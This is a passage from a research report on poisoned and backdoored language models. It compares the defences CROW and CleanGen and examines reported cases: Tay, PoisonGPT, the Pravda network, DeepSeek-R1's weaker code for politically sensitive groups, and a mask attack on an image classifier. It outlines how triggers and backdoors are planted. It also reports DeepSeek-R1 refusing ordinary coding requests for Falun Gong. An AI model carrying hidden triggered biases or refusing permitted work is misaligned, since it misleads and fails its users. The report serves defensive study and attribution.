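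The drop in MMLU scores understates the loss of knowledge, because the questions have four options and a model that guesses scores about 0.25. The SFT models scored 0.18 above that level before CROW and 0.07 above it afterwards, so they lost about 60% of their margin over guessing. For virtual prompt injection, the loss was nearly 30%, and the slant remained.

CROW also overcorrected some models with a positive slant. Average negativity for the positive DPO models rose from 0.15 to 0.19, and reached 0.36 in one model slanted in favour of abortion. A developer who tried to remove a suspected positive bias could end up with a model that disparages the subject.

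CleanGen brought the model's negativity under every attack to within about 0.01 of the unpoisoned model's and preserved its knowledge. However, Das and colleagues point out that it needs two language models in memory at once, which they say doubles the overhead. Li and colleagues measured a 30% delay, so the extra memory is probably a bigger burden than the extra time.

### The need for something trustworthy

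CleanGen's good results in the February 2026 tests depended on an unusually favourable reference model, the same Llama model before poisoning. A defender who had that model could use it instead of the poisoned one, which scored no higher on MMLU. The method makes sense only when the suspect model can do something that the reference can't, such as answer specialised medical questions. But specialised knowledge also makes a model assign high probability to words that a general model gives low probability, so CleanGen might remove some of the expertise along with the bias. Li and colleagues found that it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in answers to harmless prompts, but they tested general assistants, not specialised models.

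The reference must also use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so in practice it is usually a model from the same family. Such models may have learned from the same web pages. If those pages were poisoned, both models would favour the same slanted words, the ratio would stay near 1, and CleanGen would change nothing. The same would happen if the company that built the model slanted the whole family on purpose. Tests with a differently poisoned reference don't cover either case.

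CROW and fine-pruning don't need a second model, but they need data the defender knows is clean. A person can check 100 examples by reading them, although the experiments with old bird names show that harmless-looking text can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. All of these methods also require access to the model's internals or its token probabilities. Someone who uses a model only through a company's website usually has neither, so they have to rely on the company to repair it.

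## Reported cases outside the laboratory and the problem of attribution

In a laboratory, researchers know that a model is poisoned because they poisoned it. Outside, they usually have only the model's answers and must work backwards to a cause. A documented case of planted conditional bias needs evidence of three things:

1. Altered data: someone deliberately added or changed examples, and the model trained on them.
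2. A condition: the model behaves differently when the condition holds than it does on otherwise similar inputs.
3. A bias that the altered data caused: under that condition the model treats a group unfairly or slants a topic, and it would not do so after training on unaltered data.

The cause of the bias is the hardest part to establish, because it requires a comparison with a model that nobody trained.

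### Tay and PoisonGPT

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Writers often cite Tay as an early example of poisoning, and the hostile input was certainly deliberate. But Tay had no hidden trigger, and it posted its abuse in public. Users also got some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat what they typed, which a program can do without learning anything. Microsoft mentioned a vulnerability in its apology but didn't describe it, so it is unclear how much the input changed the model.

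PoisonGPT, the 2023 copy of GPT-J with edited weights, is closer to a backdoor. Mithril Security, a French company, made it to show how easily a tampered model could spread. The model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered other questions normally, so the question's topic acted as the trigger. Mithril knew the cause because it had made the change itself. However, it altered no training data, and it planted a false fact, not a bias.

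### What chatbots repeat from the Pravda network

The best-known possible case of data poisoning outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although The Decoder, a news site about AI, notes that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggests in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the operators may be publishing the material so that chatbots will reproduce it, a practice it calls "LLM grooming".

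Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, the figure that made the network famous.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. The chatbots used a Pravda link to support a false claim in four answers.

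Gemini repeated false claims at a rate of 13.5% in both countries, which works out at 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the references to Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini may have taken the claims from other websites, learned them in training or made them up, and it isn't possible to tell which from the study.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published very little. Of the 34 references, 14 came from prompts borrowed from NewsGuard and 20 from similarly narrow prompts the researchers wrote, about claims such as secret laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Planted text should have the most influence where there is little other text to compete with it, so the researchers' claim that successful grooming would also have produced references on broad subjects doesn't follow. They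 argue more convincingly that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject, which doesn't look like an attempt to fill particular gaps.

They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Both problems could have raised the 33% figure. However, their own study used only 13 prompts, and they call it preliminary.

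Later tests asked different questions and counted different things:

- ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages.
- The German broadcaster NDR ran 30 queries, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election from four AI search assistants.
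- The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that mainstream media had barely covered, in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeats a false story from the network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Refers to a Pravda site | 8% |
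| NDR | Names the Pravda network as a source | 2 of 30 |
| ISD | Cites any Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Cites a source that a hostile state owns or influences, in Russian | 34.6% |
| GDI | Repeats a contested or false claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

The highest figures need the most careful interpretation. GDI chose subjects on which chatbots were likely to find little except Russian claims. Claude presented as true 28% of the claims it repeated, and Mistral 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers in the test. The Latvian figure includes openly Russian state media and institutions, the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and the answers were generally factual.

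### Live search or training

Much of the effect comes from live search. The Swiss magazine PCtipp reported in *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* that seven of NewsGuard's ten chatbots cited particular Pravda articles, which suggests that they had looked them up. But the 2025 audit's *Additional methodological details appendix* explains that the chatbots themselves determined whether to search the web, so an answer without a link could have come from live search or from training data.

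One of GDI's examples is easier to attribute. In August 2026, the researchers asked about a village that Russia claimed to have captured in July. Developers finish collecting most training text months before they release a model, so the claim almost certainly reached the chatbots through search. Claude attributed it to Russian officials and added that it had found no independent confirmation, while Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times the researchers asked. In a separate test on 34 matched answers, blocking 191 sites reduced the number of answers that drew on them from 30 to 1. Blocking them did not clearly change how many answers agreed with the claims, possibly because other sites carried the same claims.

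Language can also act as a condition in a search system. The assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. In a similar test on the Swedish election, the figure for Russian was 20.9%. The rate did not rise before the Latvian election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants retrieve sources rather than coordinated interference.

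There is less evidence on training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the Common Crawl web archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is far more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining experiments, but those documents taught models to write gibberish, not to take a political side. Developers also filter the archive before training on it.

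The researchers tested whether propaganda had reached Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. They could not test most Pravda articles this way because most were published after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model completed an article about biological laboratories in Ukraine from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the operation's pages.

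A page's presence in the archive therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on it. Reciting an article also doesn't show that a model treats its claims as true or would repeat them when asked an ordinary question. DFRLab predicts that such material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but these tests don't measure that effect.

The better evidence that propaganda can change a model comes from research on ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, which include documentation of state-coordinated text in open training datasets, pretraining experiments, audits of commercial models and a comparison across countries. Models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

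The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, since countries with free and controlled media also differ in other ways. The pretraining experiments add evidence about cause, because researchers can control what a model is trained on. Here too, the bias depends on the language of the question, and nobody had to plant a trigger. State media write largely for human audiences, so a government could slant a model without intending to.

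### Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides the clearest measurement of conditional behavior in a released model. The American security company tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer, by running the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and added phrases about who the code was for to the instructions. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 answers. Another language model scored the security of the code and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

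Without any added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

That comparison is weaker than it looks. It changes two things at once, since the code is for an industrial control system as well as for Tibet, and CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for a control system with no location. Each combination had 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so several would be expected among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Effects across several related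 subjects are more persuasive than any one percentage.

CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Applications for a football fan club had flaws too, but much less serious ones.

The model's refusals look more like the result of deliberate training. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then ended with a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

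CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It points out that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training to meet this requirement may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association may then have affected the code it writes. This would be unplanned generalisation, like the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it.

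DeepSeek also trained a Llama model on R1's answers, and the resulting smaller model often showed stronger effects than R1. This suggests that the answers carried the bias, although CrowdStrike gives no figures for the original Llama model with the same phrases. If the answers did carry it, other developers who train on them could unknowingly pass on a conditional bias.

### A group-specific trigger in a model nobody altered

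An October 2026 study shows that even a trigger with very different effects on two groups does not prove poisoning. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, attacked FalconsAI, a publicly available classifier that labels images as normal or unsafe for work. They could only submit pictures and read the scores, and they changed neither the training data nor the weights. Their method searches for a mask, a fixed pattern of changes to a picture:

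1. A program generates 32 random masks that alter the brightness, colour, compression or shape of different parts of a picture.
2. It applies each mask to photographs of faces and submits the results to the classifier.
3. It scores each mask by how well the classifier's two labels then separate two groups of people.
4. It combines and modifies the best masks and repeats the process for up to 1,000 rounds.

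One search took about five hours and up to 26 million queries. The best mask separated Black and white faces with 86% accuracy on 500 test photographs. Accuracy was lower for age and gender, at 64% to 66%.

In every run, the ethnicity masks made the classifier label white faces unsafe. With the best mask, it labelled 211 of 250 white people and 31 of 250 Black people unsafe. If all the photographs were ordinary portraits, the correct label was always "normal", so accuracy was 15.6% for white people and 87.6% for Black people. That gives a PBias of 72 points, higher than TrojFair achieved on faces with a deliberately planted backdoor.

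The large gap could arise even if the classifier had not learned a prejudice. The masks mostly make broad changes to colour and brightness, which may push lighter skin past a threshold that darker skin does not reach. In another test, Cerreta and Costa used the same method to make a classifier of handwritten digits separate the letters A and B with 96% accuracy, although it had learned nothing about letters. A model can contain enough information to distinguish two groups without treating them differently on normal inputs.

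The researchers report that white faces ended up as "unsafe" in all 12 of their runs on ethnicity, and suggest that unbalanced training data might explain it. They acknowledge that this result doesn't establish a bias in the data. It may not even be evidence of one, because the published scoring formula assigns each group a label in advance. If the 12 runs used that formula, it determined which group the search would try to label "unsafe".

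### Why a conditional bias does not identify its cause

A conditional bias can come from poisoned data, but also from unbalanced data, a developer's content policy, unplanned generalisation, web search or a carefully chosen input. How strongly it points to poisoning depends on how common the other causes are. Suppose, as an invented example, that one deployed model in 1,000 is poisoned and that every poisoned model shows a conditional bias when tested, but that 5% of the others show a similar one:

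P(poisoned | bias) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Even if a test for the bias were perfectly reliable, poisoning would then be the cause of only 2% of the biases it detected. More tests of the model's answers would measure the bias more precisely but would not distinguish between causes that produce the same answers.

| Case | Altered training data | Condition | Bias that the data caused |
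|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Hostile input, with an unknown effect on the model | None hidden | Open abuse, partly from repeating users' words |
| PoisonGPT | None, since Mithril edited the weights | Subject of the question | A false fact, caused by the edit |
| Pravda network | Pages in a web archive, with no proof that a model trained on them | Mostly narrow subjects | Not shown, and search explains much of the effect |
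| State-controlled media | Present in open training datasets, but not evidently aimed at models | Language of the question | Supported by pretraining experiments |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None shown | Politically sensitive groups and places | Less secure code, cause unknown |
| FalconsAI | None shown | A mask over the picture | A large gap between groups, without any known poisoning |

None of these is a confirmed case of someone using poisoned data to plant triggered bias in a deployed system. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a well-made backdoor would pass ordinary tests and an outsider who found one could rarely prove where it came from.

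### Records that would settle it

Most of the missing evidence is in developers' hands. Five kinds of record would help:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The training text, with web addresses and collection dates | Whether the suspected material was there, and who published it |
| Filtering and deduplication logs | Whether the material survived, and in how many copies |
| Authors and instructions for fine-tuning examples and ratings | Whether a contributor or the developer introduced the behaviour |
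| The order of the training data, and saved checkpoints | Whether the bias appeared after the model read the material |
| The documents retrieved for each answer | Whether the bias came from live search |

*TildeOpen LLM (2026)*, for example, describes how its developers excluded web domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data. If a model with that filter still repeated the network's claims, a researcher could check whether these came from other sources.

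These records show that data was present, but not that it caused anything. The direct test is to train again without the suspected examples S:

Effect of S = bias of Train(D) − bias of Train(D without S)

D is the full training dataset, and researchers must test both models on the same questions under the same condition. They would need several runs of each, since results can change with the random seed. Retraining a large model is expensive, but a developer could start from a checkpoint saved just before the model was trained on the suspected data. A positive result would establish the cause but not the motive, which requires evidence about whoever supplied the examples.

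Outsiders can run parts of this test without the records. For the Pravda network, they could ask the same questions with web search switched off and compare models whose training data ends before and after the network's rapid growth. If the newer models repeated the network's claims more often, that would point to training, although other text from the same period could also explain it. For DeepSeek-R1, they could test for the effect in the base model, which DeepSeek published separately. If only R1 wrote worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the cause would lie in the later training, and the next step would be to check DeepSeek's fine-tuning records.
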